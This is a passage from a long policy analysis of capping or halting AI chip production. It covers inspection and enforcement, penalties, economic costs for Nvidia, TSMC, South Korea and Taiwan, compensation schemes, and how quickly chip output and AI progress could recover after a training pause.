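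Inspectors for a chip cap would have fewer sites but would spend much more time at each. Suppose four were always on duty at each of 30 sites (fabs, memory plants and packaging plants). Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so this would require 600 inspectors. At €200,000 each, they would cost €120 million a year, half the price of one EUV machine. Monitoring data centres would need many more people, so it would cost more than monitoring production.

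Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. The smallest diversion that matters is also a larger share of a fab's output than of a large reprocessing plant's. Japan's plant at Rokkasho, for example, is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in liquid. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence.

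But inspecting chips would threaten more trade secrets than counting boxes of wafers, which reveals little. Identifying a design may require access to the circuit layout, which Apple or Nvidia would not want a foreign official to see. Inspectors could limit the exposure by examining the layout on a computer that never leaves the fab and recording only a few facts, such as die area and memory connections. They would still learn a lot about each customer's orders.

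The politics would also be harder. The IAEA carries out its strictest inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China open only selected civilian sites to inspectors. A chip cap would need full inspections in both countries. China would also want proof that TSMC was complying, and might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state. One precedent for avoiding that dispute is the IAEA's inspection of Taiwan's nuclear plants, which has continued for decades even though Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in the early 1970s.

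### Penalties for companies and states

Fines alone would not deter a large chipmaker. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Making 100,000 accelerators takes 4,700 wafers, which are worth about $118 million at $25,000 each. The maximum fine would therefore be around $235 million, or 0.5% of TSMC's quarterly revenue. TSMC would be far more afraid of losing access to American software or machine servicing. Regulators could also cut its next quota by several times the number of missing chips.

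Individuals face heavier penalties. A California man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, and that it claims an 18-fold rise in fines for export violations.

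The same investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. Commerce officials began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024 and visited it in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that month, but a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia argues that it had the government's permission. By November 2026 officials had confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. A developer could complete several training runs during an investigation this long. Inspectors would need the power to stop shipments and switch off suspicious clusters immediately, before a court decided who was guilty.

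States are harder to punish than companies. Under the November rule, the US may blacklist companies or impose import restrictions in response to countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Members of an agreement could also refuse to supply an offender with chips, machines or maintenance. These measures would hurt Malaysia or the Netherlands badly. They would have less effect on China, which already faces most of them, and nobody could easily impose them on the United States.

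The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided that problem by letting any major party restore UN sanctions without a new vote, and European governments did so in 2025. A chip agreement could similarly specify how much each side may raise its output if the other exceeds its quota. This would reduce the cheater's advantage, but it would also add to the chip stockpile that the cap was meant to limit.

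## What would a cap cost, and who would pay?

A full halt to AI chip production would end more than $430 billion a year of sales at Nvidia alone. South Korea and Taiwan would lose the most relative to the size of their economies, while companies that already own AI chips might gain. There is no well-known economic model of a chip cap, so these estimates rest on company accounts and simple arithmetic. Harpaz expects a halt to cost trillions of dollars but doesn't show a calculation.

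The training pause would cause part of the loss, because companies barred from training new models need fewer chips. Only the rest would be a cost of the cap. UBS attributes about half of the demand for AI computing to training. Deloitte, quoted in Normal Computing's *ai inference needs new hardware*, projects that inference will make up two thirds of AI computing in 2026, which would leave one third for training.

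### Sales at risk

The table shows each company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 or the nearest fiscal quarter. Nvidia reports its data-centre sales separately, but the other companies' AI revenue is harder to isolate.

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion from data centres |
| Samsung's chip division | $110.2 billion | HBM, plus ordinary memory and storage for AI servers |
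| SK Hynix | $78.2 billion | The same products |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | At most $31.8 billion, its sales for high-performance computing |
| ASML | About $13 billion | Machines for TSMC and the memory makers |

The Samsung figure comes from *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026), and the SK Hynix figure from *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (Hardwareluxx, 2026). Micron and Broadcom would also lose heavily. In their 2025 fiscal years, Micron's total revenue was about $37 billion and Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion. Memory prices have risen steeply since then, and so have shipments of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies.

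Adding up the figures in the table would count the same money more than once, because Nvidia pays TSMC and the memory makers out of its own sales. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit. Its net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion, compared with about $24 billion at TSMC.

The memory makers' losses would depend mostly on prices, because they could sell ordinary memory instead of HBM. Hardwareluxx reports that SK Hynix's DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties in one quarter. The company's operating margin reached 80%, so a fall in prices would cost it far more than idle HBM equipment would.

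Nvidia's revenue forecast gives a baseline for comparing policies. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If its first quarter this year brought in $80 billion, this year's total will be roughly $420 billion and next year's nearly $740 billion. At their present share, data centres would account for about $690 billion of next year's revenue.

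| Policy | Nvidia's data-centre sales next fiscal year | Shortfall from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $690 billion | None |
| Cap at today's output, with no change in price | $430 billion | $260 billion |
| Inference-only chips, once available | $345–460 billion | $230–345 billion |
| Full halt | Little after the first few months | Up to $690 billion |

The inference-only row assumes that half to two thirds of demand remains and that Nvidia keeps its share of it, which is far from certain. Chips like Taalas's HC1 need neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so a switch to them would reduce SK Hynix's HBM sales even if total chip sales did not fall. Until inference-only chips were ready, sales would depend on whether governments let existing production lines keep running.

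The hardwired pause would also create demand, because owners would have to replace their training-capable chips. Replacing 55 million H100-equivalents at $10,000 each, for example, would bring chipmakers $550 billion. Owners would have to pay this unless governments did.

A cap at today's output would especially hurt ASML, because it sells machines mainly to companies that want to expand or upgrade. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If TSMC could make no more AI chips than it does now, its own sales might hardly fall, but it would need far fewer new machines.

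### The most exposed economies

South Korea's chip profits have become very large relative to its economy. Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, up from 12.2 trillion a year earlier, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). SK Hynix made 83.3 trillion won, up 632%, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). If a cap ended the memory shortage and profits fell back to last year's level, the two companies would earn about 167 trillion won less each quarter. That is about 25% of South Korea's average quarterly GDP in 2025.

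This is close to a worst case. Household incomes would also fall by much less at first, because much of the profit goes to shareholders, many of them foreign. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. But wages, tax revenue and construction would fall later. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Samsung tiếp tục lập kỷ lục lợi nhuận nhờ làn sóng AI* (2026) reports that the two companies plan to invest 800 trillion won in a new chip centre. South Korea's central bank has warned that the country's growing reliance on semiconductors could make any AI-related downturn worse. Chips already made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025, before the steepest price rises.

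A cap would affect Taiwan more through the number of chips sold than through their price. At the third-quarter rate, TSMC's high-performance computing sales come to $127 billion a year, or about 14% of Taiwan's 2025 output. These sales add less than that to Taiwan's economy because TSMC imports machines and materials, but the figure also leaves out the Taiwanese companies that assemble AI servers. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, largely because its exports rose by about a third. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) says Taiwan's leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. They were discussing only sales to China, and a worldwide cap would affect far more of TSMC's business.

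The Netherlands depends much less on one company. ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion equaled a little under 3% of Dutch output, and it buys many of its parts abroad. A cap would badly hurt the region around ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven but would be unlikely to cause a national recession by itself.

Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth differ mainly in how they treat imports. *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI* (Powell, 2026), a critical essay on the boom, cites two. Morningstar attributes 1.1 percentage points of the 2.3% growth in the first three quarters of 2026 to technology and AI investment. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts the contribution at 0.47 points after subtracting imported hardware. The lower figure is the better guide to how a cap would affect American output, because an accelerator made in Taiwan adds nothing to that output when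 an American company buys it. The loss would come from lower spending on the buildings, power equipment and installation work that go with the chips.

A contribution to growth also reflects the increase in spending, not its total. If AI investment stayed at its 2026 level, it would stop adding to growth but would not reduce output, whereas a full halt would. Powell estimates in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble* that the largest technology companies will invest $730 billion in 2026. If 40% of that pays for American goods and labour, ending all of it would directly remove about $290 billion, or just under 1% of US output.

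Falling share prices would add to this. Harpaz puts the market value of large American companies with medium or high exposure to AI at around $20 trillion. If that value fell by a fifth, shareholders would lose $4 trillion. Economists often assume that households cut their spending by about three cents for each dollar of lost wealth, which would reduce spending by another $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of output. The two effects together would cancel more than half of a year's growth at the 2026 rate. A deep recession would require further damage, most likely through lending.

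### Lost sales and lost welfare

A chipmaker's lost sales are a poor measure of what society loses. If a factory doesn't make a chip, the materials, electricity and labour can be used for something else. But users lose any benefit they would have gained beyond the price they paid. A cap also makes existing chips scarcer, which moves money from users to owners.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 chips exist and factories would add 50 more. With the new chips, each chip rents for $2 an hour. If a cap blocks them, the price rises steadily to $3 as users compete for the original 100. Making and running a new chip costs $1 per hour of use.

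| Group | Effect of the cap, per hour |
|---|---|
| Owners of the existing 100 chips | Gain $100 in higher rents |
| Users | Lose $125: $100 in higher rents and $25 in benefits from uses they give up |
| Makers and owners of the missing 50 chips | Lose $50 in profit |
| Everyone together | Lose $75 |

The missing chips would have earned $100 an hour in rent, so in this example the lost revenue overstates the total loss but understates the loss to users.

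Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most AI chips, so they would get most of the gain from a cap. They could also keep much of the money they now spend on new chips. Laboratories that rent chips would pay more when their contracts expired, and a new company might be unable to get enough chips at a price it could afford.

Chip rents might fall for the first nine months or so, until growing demand for inference had absorbed the chips freed from training. After that, rents would rise quickly if chip production were halted, and more slowly if it were capped at today's output.

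The value of the AI services lost to a cap is the most uncertain part of its cost. Companies buy $430 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products a year because they expect the resulting services to be worth more than that over the chips' lifetime, but they could be wrong. Powell calculates that the big technology companies' investment has risen from 8.1% of their revenue in 2023 to 34% in 2026, much faster than their income from AI. Some buyers are also paying for the chance to train or run better models, which a training pause would remove even without a cap.

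A cap would still hurt users. SK hynix (2026) points to productivity gains in software development, customer service and search, and expects companies outside the technology industry to use AI more. Harpaz acknowledges that a halt would also disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other scientific work that uses the same chips. Existing services could continue, so most of the loss would be forgone growth, and that loss would increase with every year of the pause.

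### Buyers who would gain

Memory buyers would probably gain most. Samsung and SK Hynix together sell about $188 billion of chips a quarter, nearly all of it memory. If their prices fell by 25%, customers would save about $47 billion a quarter on the same quantity. Much of the saving would go to companies building AI servers, but phone, PC and car makers would also benefit. Cheaper memory would help Samsung's own phone business but cost the company far more overall. Its mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter because components were so expensive, as Mathur reports, while its chip division made 106.5 trillion.

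Buyers of consumer processors would gain less, since phone and PC makers could use the freed wafer capacity only if prices fell steeply.

A halt would also leave more electricity for other users. The chips made in a year at the 2026 rate need nearly 39 gigawatts. Powell argues that AI is raising the cost of electricity, credit and engineers for other American companies, so ordinary manufacturers could benefit from a slowdown. But utilities have already started building for data centres. If those data centres were never built, households and other businesses might have to pay for the unused power lines and plants.

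### Debt and long-term contracts

Companies have borrowed and signed contracts on the assumption that chip production will keep growing. In a typical project, a developer borrows to build a data centre and expects to repay the loan with rent from a cloud company or AI laboratory. If a cap prevented the chips from arriving, the tenant would earn little from the site and might not be able to pay its rent. The developer could then default on the loan.

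Nvidia has taken on some of this risk itself. Tom's Hardware reports that it has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Of this, $105 billion supports one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A full halt could force Nvidia to pay on these guarantees just as it lost most of its revenue. Technology companies also issued more than $200 billion of AI-related bonds in 2025, according to Powell, so losses could reach pension funds and insurers.

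Under its supply contracts, Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity. It expects to take $69 billion of this by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and the rest later. SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These agreements usually last five years and include deposits and agreed price ranges (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Samsung wants long-term contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity until 2030.

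A government order would determine who bore these losses, because contracts often excuse a party from doing what the law forbids. If Nvidia could cancel its orders, its suppliers would lose the expected sales. Otherwise, Nvidia would owe more than a year's profit for parts it wasn't allowed to use. Governments could prevent many disputes over these orders by announcing the cap a year ahead, since about 70% of Nvidia's commitments fall due by January 2028. But a year's notice would let factories add another year of chips to the stockpile and encourage buyers to hoard.

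Chipmakers could survive a sudden stop better than data-centre developers. SK Hynix, for example, holds 98.7 trillion won more in cash than it owes. Loans secured by unfinished buildings would become riskier, but loans secured by installed chips would become safer if the cap raised the chips' value.

### Compensation

Governments might have to pay some companies and countries to cooperate, whether or not the law required compensation. The cost would depend mostly on whom they paid, and keeping TSMC's fabs busy would be surprisingly cheap.

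Take the earlier example, in which a cap frees 100,000 three-nanometre wafers a month. Suppose phone and PC makers buy 60,000 of them at the normal price of $25,000, and the other 40,000 sell for only $6,300 each. Governments could guarantee the full price by paying the difference:

$$40{,}000 \times 12 \times (\$25{,}000 - \$6{,}300) \approx \$9.0 \text{ billion a year}$$

The sum leaves out five-nanometre wafers and packaging, so the full bill for TSMC could be several times higher. That would still be far less than the cost of replacing Nvidia's profit, which is $261 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. Governments need TSMC's cooperation to enforce a cap more than they need Nvidia's, and they have less reason to protect the income of Nvidia's shareholders.

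Owners of existing chips could pay for the guarantee out of their gains. A charge of $9 billion a year, spread over 55 million H100-equivalents, would be about $164 a year for each. The United States has made an industry fund its own adjustment before. When it abolished its tobacco quotas in 2004, it charged tobacco companies for the roughly $10 billion it paid growers and quota owners over ten years.

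Krueger's plan to buy back existing chips would cost much more, at least $550 billion at $10,000 per H100-equivalent. The price would rise if governments halted production first, because the remaining chips would become scarcer. Setting the buyback price before announcing the halt would avoid this.

Rights to make the permitted chips could also serve as compensation, because scarcity would make them valuable. Suppose a company has $100 of sales and $25 of production costs. If a quota cuts its output by 75% and the price doubles, its sales fall to $50 and its costs to about $6. Its profit falls by only about 42%, from $75 to $44. Governments could give the rights to producers in Taiwan and South Korea at no cost to taxpayers, although users would pay higher prices. If governments auctioned the rights instead, they would collect much of the profit and could use it to help workers or data-centre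 lenders.

### Would it crash the economy?

Nautilus introduces the hardwired pause as a plan that "would not crash the U.S. economy". Its proposers argue in Mint that countries could keep the economic benefits of running AI models while they stopped training new ones. The article includes no cost estimate.

This argument is convincing for businesses that use today's models, since their services would continue and could grow. It is weaker for investors, because share prices reflect expected sales of better models and the chips to train them, and those sales would disappear on the first day. The arithmetic above suggests that the direct effects of even a full halt would be too small to crash the US economy unless lenders also suffered heavy losses. South Korea could face a crash under a full halt, and a hardwired pause might not prevent one if inference-only chips used little HBM.

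Industry representatives think the harm would go beyond lost investment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, argues that a ban on superintelligence would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. It points to AI's contributions to medicine, materials science and climate research, and would rather have governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. ITIF was not discussing a chip cap, but its concern about lost research applies to one. Today's models could still contribute to that research during a pause, so the loss depends on how much better future models would have been.

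The market analyst Zavier Wong says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly feel the effect if AI laboratories slowed the development of new models and the biggest buyers spent less. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, suggested in September 2026 that the laboratories' warnings about AI cyberattacks doubled as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026). Even if he was right about their motives, that wouldn't show what a cap would cost.

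Harpaz accepts that stopping now would probably cause a recession, but argues that waiting would make it worse. In 2023, he says, a halt would have cost tens of billions of dollars of venture capital, whereas by early 2026 much of the stock market depended on AI. Later events support him, because each new contract or loan adds to the losses that a sudden halt would cause. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and SK Hynix says its memory is effectively sold out until 2029.

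The cost of a cap might not keep rising, though. If investors lost confidence in AI and spending fell on its own, a cap would cost less. It might also meet less resistance, since a company with unsold chips has little reason to oppose a limit on making more.

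## How fast would chip output and progress recover afterwards?

AI chip production could return to its old level in about a year if factories spent the pause making other advanced chips and kept their memory-stacking and packaging lines in working order. If the factories had closed, recovery would take roughly four to six years. AI progress could recover sooner than chip production, since developers would still have their old chips and could use any training methods researchers had found during the pause.

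### Lead times

After a restart, new accelerators can't be assembled until their slowest component is ready. A leading-edge processor wafer spends three months or more in the fab. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about six months, because the chips must be stacked and tested after they leave the fab. Packaging, testing and delivery add about two months. Even if every production line were ready, customers would wait about eight months for the first new accelerators.

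If companies had scrapped their packaging lines, they would have to order equipment and find space for it. The former LCD factory that TSMC is converting for packaging should be running at large scale a little over two years after its purchase in August 2024. A new fab takes longer. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses older processes, started volume production 32 months after construction began in April 2022. Its first fab in Arizona, which uses a more advanced process, took about three and a half years.

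Lithography machines would probably not delay a rebuilt AI chip industry if ASML were still in business. At the exposure rates used earlier for monitoring, about 13 EUV machines could print the processor dies for 35 million H100-equivalents a year, the projected output for 2026. ASML can make that many machines in less than three months. If ASML and Zeiss had closed too, someone would have to rebuild a network of thousands of suppliers.

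Nobody has ever stopped and restarted this industry, so the times below are rough estimates.

| State of the industry when the pause ends | First new accelerators | Return to old output |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs busy with other chips, stacking and packaging lines maintained | 8 months | About 1 year |
| Fabs busy, stacking and packaging lines gone | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| All lines idle but maintained, after a year or two | 9–12 months | 1–2 years |
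| All lines idle but maintained, after ten years | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| Fabs closed, equipment makers still operating | 3–4 years | 4–6 years |
| Fabs and equipment makers closed | Perhaps 6–8 years | A decade or more |

A hardwired pause could end in either of the first two positions. Fabs would keep making inference-only chips and might get plenty of practice at introducing new products. The newsletter article *AI baked into silicon* claims that Taalas can build a different model into its chip in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers. But these chips need no HBM or advanced packaging, so companies might not maintain those production lines. The plan described in Mint also phases out the old training-capable chips, so developers would have little to train on until new ones arrived.

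### Past interruptions

Fabs have usually recovered from accidents within days or months.

| Plant | Interruption | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, Yokkaichi | Voltage drop of 0.07 seconds, December 2010 | Full operation in two days |
| Renesas, Naka | Earthquake, March 2011 | Restart in June, full supply in late September |
| Toshiba and Western Digital, Yokkaichi | 13-minute power cut, June 2019 | About a month |
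| Samsung, Austin | Power cut in a winter storm, February 2021 | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Naka | Fire, March 2021 | Restart in four weeks, full capacity in 14 |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Earthquake, April 2024 | Three days |

An interruption can reduce output by far more than the downtime alone would, because it can ruin wafers that are partway through production. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that the 2010 voltage drop reduced Toshiba's production for the quarter by a fifth, and that the 2019 power cut reduced the world's flash memory output for the quarter by about 16%.

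Supply chains have sometimes taken longer to recover than the damaged plant took to repair. In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. Memory prices more than doubled in four weeks, although chipmakers found other resins within a week. The factory took over four months to repair, and the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, mostly for other reasons.

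The Thai floods of October 2011 hit plants that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. Shipments took until September 2012 to recover. The backup company Backblaze paid more per gigabyte for two years, and prices never returned to their old trend. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes. Gwern had predicted 79 by extending the earlier trend from the higher prices after the flood. The flood was not the only cause, because hard drive makers were also merging and buyers were turning to tablets.

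In all these cases, the staff were still there and customers were waiting. The memory makers' production cuts of 2023 are closer to a deliberate cap. Micron began cutting production in late 2022 after prices collapsed, and Samsung followed in April 2023. By mid-2024 the main DRAM lines were running close to capacity again. Demand largely determined the timing, so the episode shows only that manufacturers can idle part of their capacity for about a year and bring it back without much trouble. They also cut investment, which left them less room to expand when AI demand took off.

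### What a long halt would erode

After ten years, many of the engineers who knew how to make accelerators would have retired or changed careers. Written instructions preserve only part of what they know. The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads. Production stopped in 1989, and when the government needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity that their cleaner new process removed.

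A fab that kept making phone chips would preserve most of the skills needed to make AI chips. Memory makers would still know how to make DRAM, but they could lose their experience in stacking it. Yields on the first new accelerators would probably be low while engineers relearned stacking.

Losing small suppliers may be the biggest obstacle to recovery. Many of the materials in an accelerator also go into ordinary computer chips, so the companies that make those materials would survive a cap. A company such as South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor, which makes machines for bonding HBM stacks, depends much more on AI. Investors might refuse to support such companies through a long halt. In September 2026, mere calls for a slowdown cut Nvidia's share price by 3% in a day, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6%, the Los Angeles Times reported.

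The best historical comparison may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which stopped most battleship construction until the late 1930s. The United States finished no battleships between 1923 and 1941. It then built the first new one in about three and a half years, about as long as before the treaty, because its shipyards had continued to build cruisers and aircraft carriers. Britain had more trouble because its specialised armour plate industry had shrunk so much that the navy had to order some plate from Czechoslovakia.

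### Could several process nodes arrive at once?

If governments froze only AI chips, phone chips would keep moving to new process nodes, and Nvidia could design accelerators for the newest node during the freeze. The first accelerators made afterwards could then skip several nodes and might combine several years of improvements. At the historical rate of 30% a year, three years of improvements would give 2.2 times as much computing power per dollar.

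A ban on volume production at all new nodes would make such a jump harder, because engineers learn how to raise yields mainly by making chips in quantity, and each node builds on the one before. Intel took too large a step with its 10nm process, which it designed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, rather than the usual two times. It planned to start production in 2016 but didn't reach high volume until 2019, by which time TSMC had overtaken it. In 2021 Intel promised to regain the lead by 2025, but it didn't begin volume production on 18A, the process meant to achieve this, until late 2025.

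Intel never stopped developing new processes, but it still took about nine years to produce a serious competitor to TSMC's best process. GlobalFoundries, another chip manufacturer, abandoned its 7nm process in 2018 and hasn't returned to the leading edge. After a general freeze, companies would more likely introduce the delayed processes over several years than all at once.

### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

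Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) found no good example of such catch-up growth. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then rapidly returned to its old trend because an important input had kept improving.

The land speed record came closest to this pattern. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, and the record rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since one generation needed three changes that had to work together.

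Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. And if the paused technology is a major buyer of one of its inputs, that input will probably improve more slowly too. He expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he considers an overhang plausible.

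One reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record partly supports this objection, because engines were the bottleneck there and partial catch-up occurred. Heninger's point about inputs is also weaker for a training pause without a cap, since demand for inference would keep chip sales high. His findings are therefore more reassuring about a pause that includes a cap.

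In a forum discussion of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, one participant proposed the naval treaty as a counterexample. The American carrier fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers at the start of the war to 61.2 in 1945, with each small escort carrier counted as 0.3. Aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty limited ships. Heninger replied that the available tonnage data weren't accurate to within a factor of two, and that the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation. Another participant added that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. The war probably did matter more than the treaty, but a chip agreement might also end in a crisis, with governments willing to spend whatever a rapid build-up required.

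### Five years after the pause

Suppose a three-year pause begins in January 2027 with 55 million H100-equivalents in existence. Without a cap, spending on chips stays level and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. After the pause, the computing power of new chips grows by 50% a year.

After a full halt, factories that made other products during the pause reach half of their normal chip output in the first year and all of it in the second, and their output then grows by 50% a year. Factories that closed make no chips for the first three years, half of their old output in the fourth, and all of it in the fifth. The calculation assumes that no chips wear out. The growth rates are also assumptions, and the figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

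| Policy during the pause | When the pause ends | 1 year later | 3 years later | 5 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 237 | 352 | 784 | 1,758 |
| Halt, with better chips ready to manufacture | 55 | 93 | 286 | 718 |
| Halt, with chip technology also frozen | 55 | 73 | 160 | 357 |
| Halt, with factories closed and technology frozen | 55 | 55 | 55 | 108 |

Without a cap, developers have 4.3 times the original computing power on the day the pause ends. After a halt, they would need a little over two and a half years to reach that amount if better chips were ready, and about four years if technology had also stood still. Growth after a halt could be very fast: the second row shows a 13-fold increase in five years, compared with 7-fold in the first. But even if output doubled every year once the factories were back to normal, the stock would be about 1,250 million after five years,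 still less than without a cap.

Gan's model gives a sense of what this would mean for AI progress. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. If a laboratory pauses at the beginning and has $k$ times as much computing power when it resumes, the model's equations give the remaining time in months as

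$$\tau = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{1.5} - 1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

If computing power keeps doubling every six months through a three-year pause, $k$ is 64 and the whole period takes 3.6 months. With the 4.3-fold growth in the table, it takes 11 months. After a complete halt in chip production, $k$ is 1 and it takes the original 18 months, or about 32 months if no new chips arrive during that time. The inputs are illustrative, but the results show how a cap could give governments more time to respond after training resumes.

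### Better algorithms on the same chips

Gan assumes that both countries stop research on more capable AI during the pause. If research continued, algorithms would keep improving even if hardware didn't. At the low end of the estimates cited earlier, new methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, the original 55 million H100-equivalents would be equivalent to 27 times as many for training. Without a cap on hardware, the combined increase would be 116-fold, so the halt would remove only the smaller factor in the overhang, about 4.3.

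Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers couldn't test their ideas in frontier training runs. Methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, it would be 3.4 times as high after three years and 58 times as high after ten.

Governments could try to restrict this research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that checks on monitored chips can't rule out progress in secret data centres, where developers could then use it to train models. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post from July 2026, suggests that any policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to control. In a long pause, better algorithms might therefore cause the agreement to collapse before governments decided to end it.

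Other preparations could add to the jump. A participant in the overhang discussion expects developers to spend a pause building simulators, robot software and specialised chips that more powerful models could use as soon as those models became legal. Most of this work would also be useful for existing models, so governments would have little reason to forbid it.

### Lifting a cap in steps

Harpaz argues that governments can address the algorithms that accumulate during a hardware moratorium by lifting it gradually. This would work well for chips, since factories would need months or years to expand. But a limit on new chips would not slow the first training runs, which developers could do on the chips they already had.

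Governments would therefore also need to limit training compute at a level that accounts for better algorithms. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's training run used 250,000 H100-equivalents and methods became 27 times as efficient during the pause. A run of the same length on about 9,000 H100-equivalents would then produce a similar model. If governments set the initial limit at 9,000 and doubled it every six months, it would reach 250,000 after about two years and five months. Developers would need no new chips for training until then, so governments could leave the production cap in place for most of that time.

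The steps would also have to be reversible. *AI breakout time* proposes setting limits so that a developer would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The stricter the limits on chips, the more capable the permitted models could be, and vice versa. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge could lower the limits and even order companies to destroy their newest models, but it couldn't recall an open model that people had already downloaded. Governments could hold newly made chips in guarded storage until they were confident in a step, but destroying chips already in use would be expensive and unpopular.

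Fixing the restart date in advance, rather than deciding it later, can weaken the incentive to cheat near the end of a pause. In Gan's 36-month example, a country that began cheating after month 31.8 wouldn't catch up with the leader before the scheduled restart, so it would gain less by breaking the agreement. But the date might arrive before safety research was ready. One compromise is to schedule regular reviews and publish the conditions for each step in advance, keeping the current limit in force if developers fail to meet them.

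Companies would prepare for any announced increase in a cap. The European Union raised its milk quotas by 1% a year before abolishing them in 2015. Irish farmers enlarged their herds in advance, and their milk output rose by about 13% that year. Chipmakers could similarly build factories and store unpackaged dies before a cap rose. To keep the increases small in practice, governments would have to limit capacity and stocks as well as sales.

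The steps might also never begin. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a foreseeable jump in capability could make people afraid to end a long moratorium, so they might extend it repeatedly or lift it very slowly. Heninger expects the political coalition behind a temporary ban to fight for its renewal. Suppliers that doubted the cap would ever end would have little reason to keep their specialised staff and equipment.

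A sudden collapse of the agreement would cancel every remaining step. Governments that had closed the HBM stacking and packaging lines might therefore reopen them only late in the schedule. Waiting would make a planned recovery more expensive, but if the agreement failed, output would probably take two to three years to recover instead of one.
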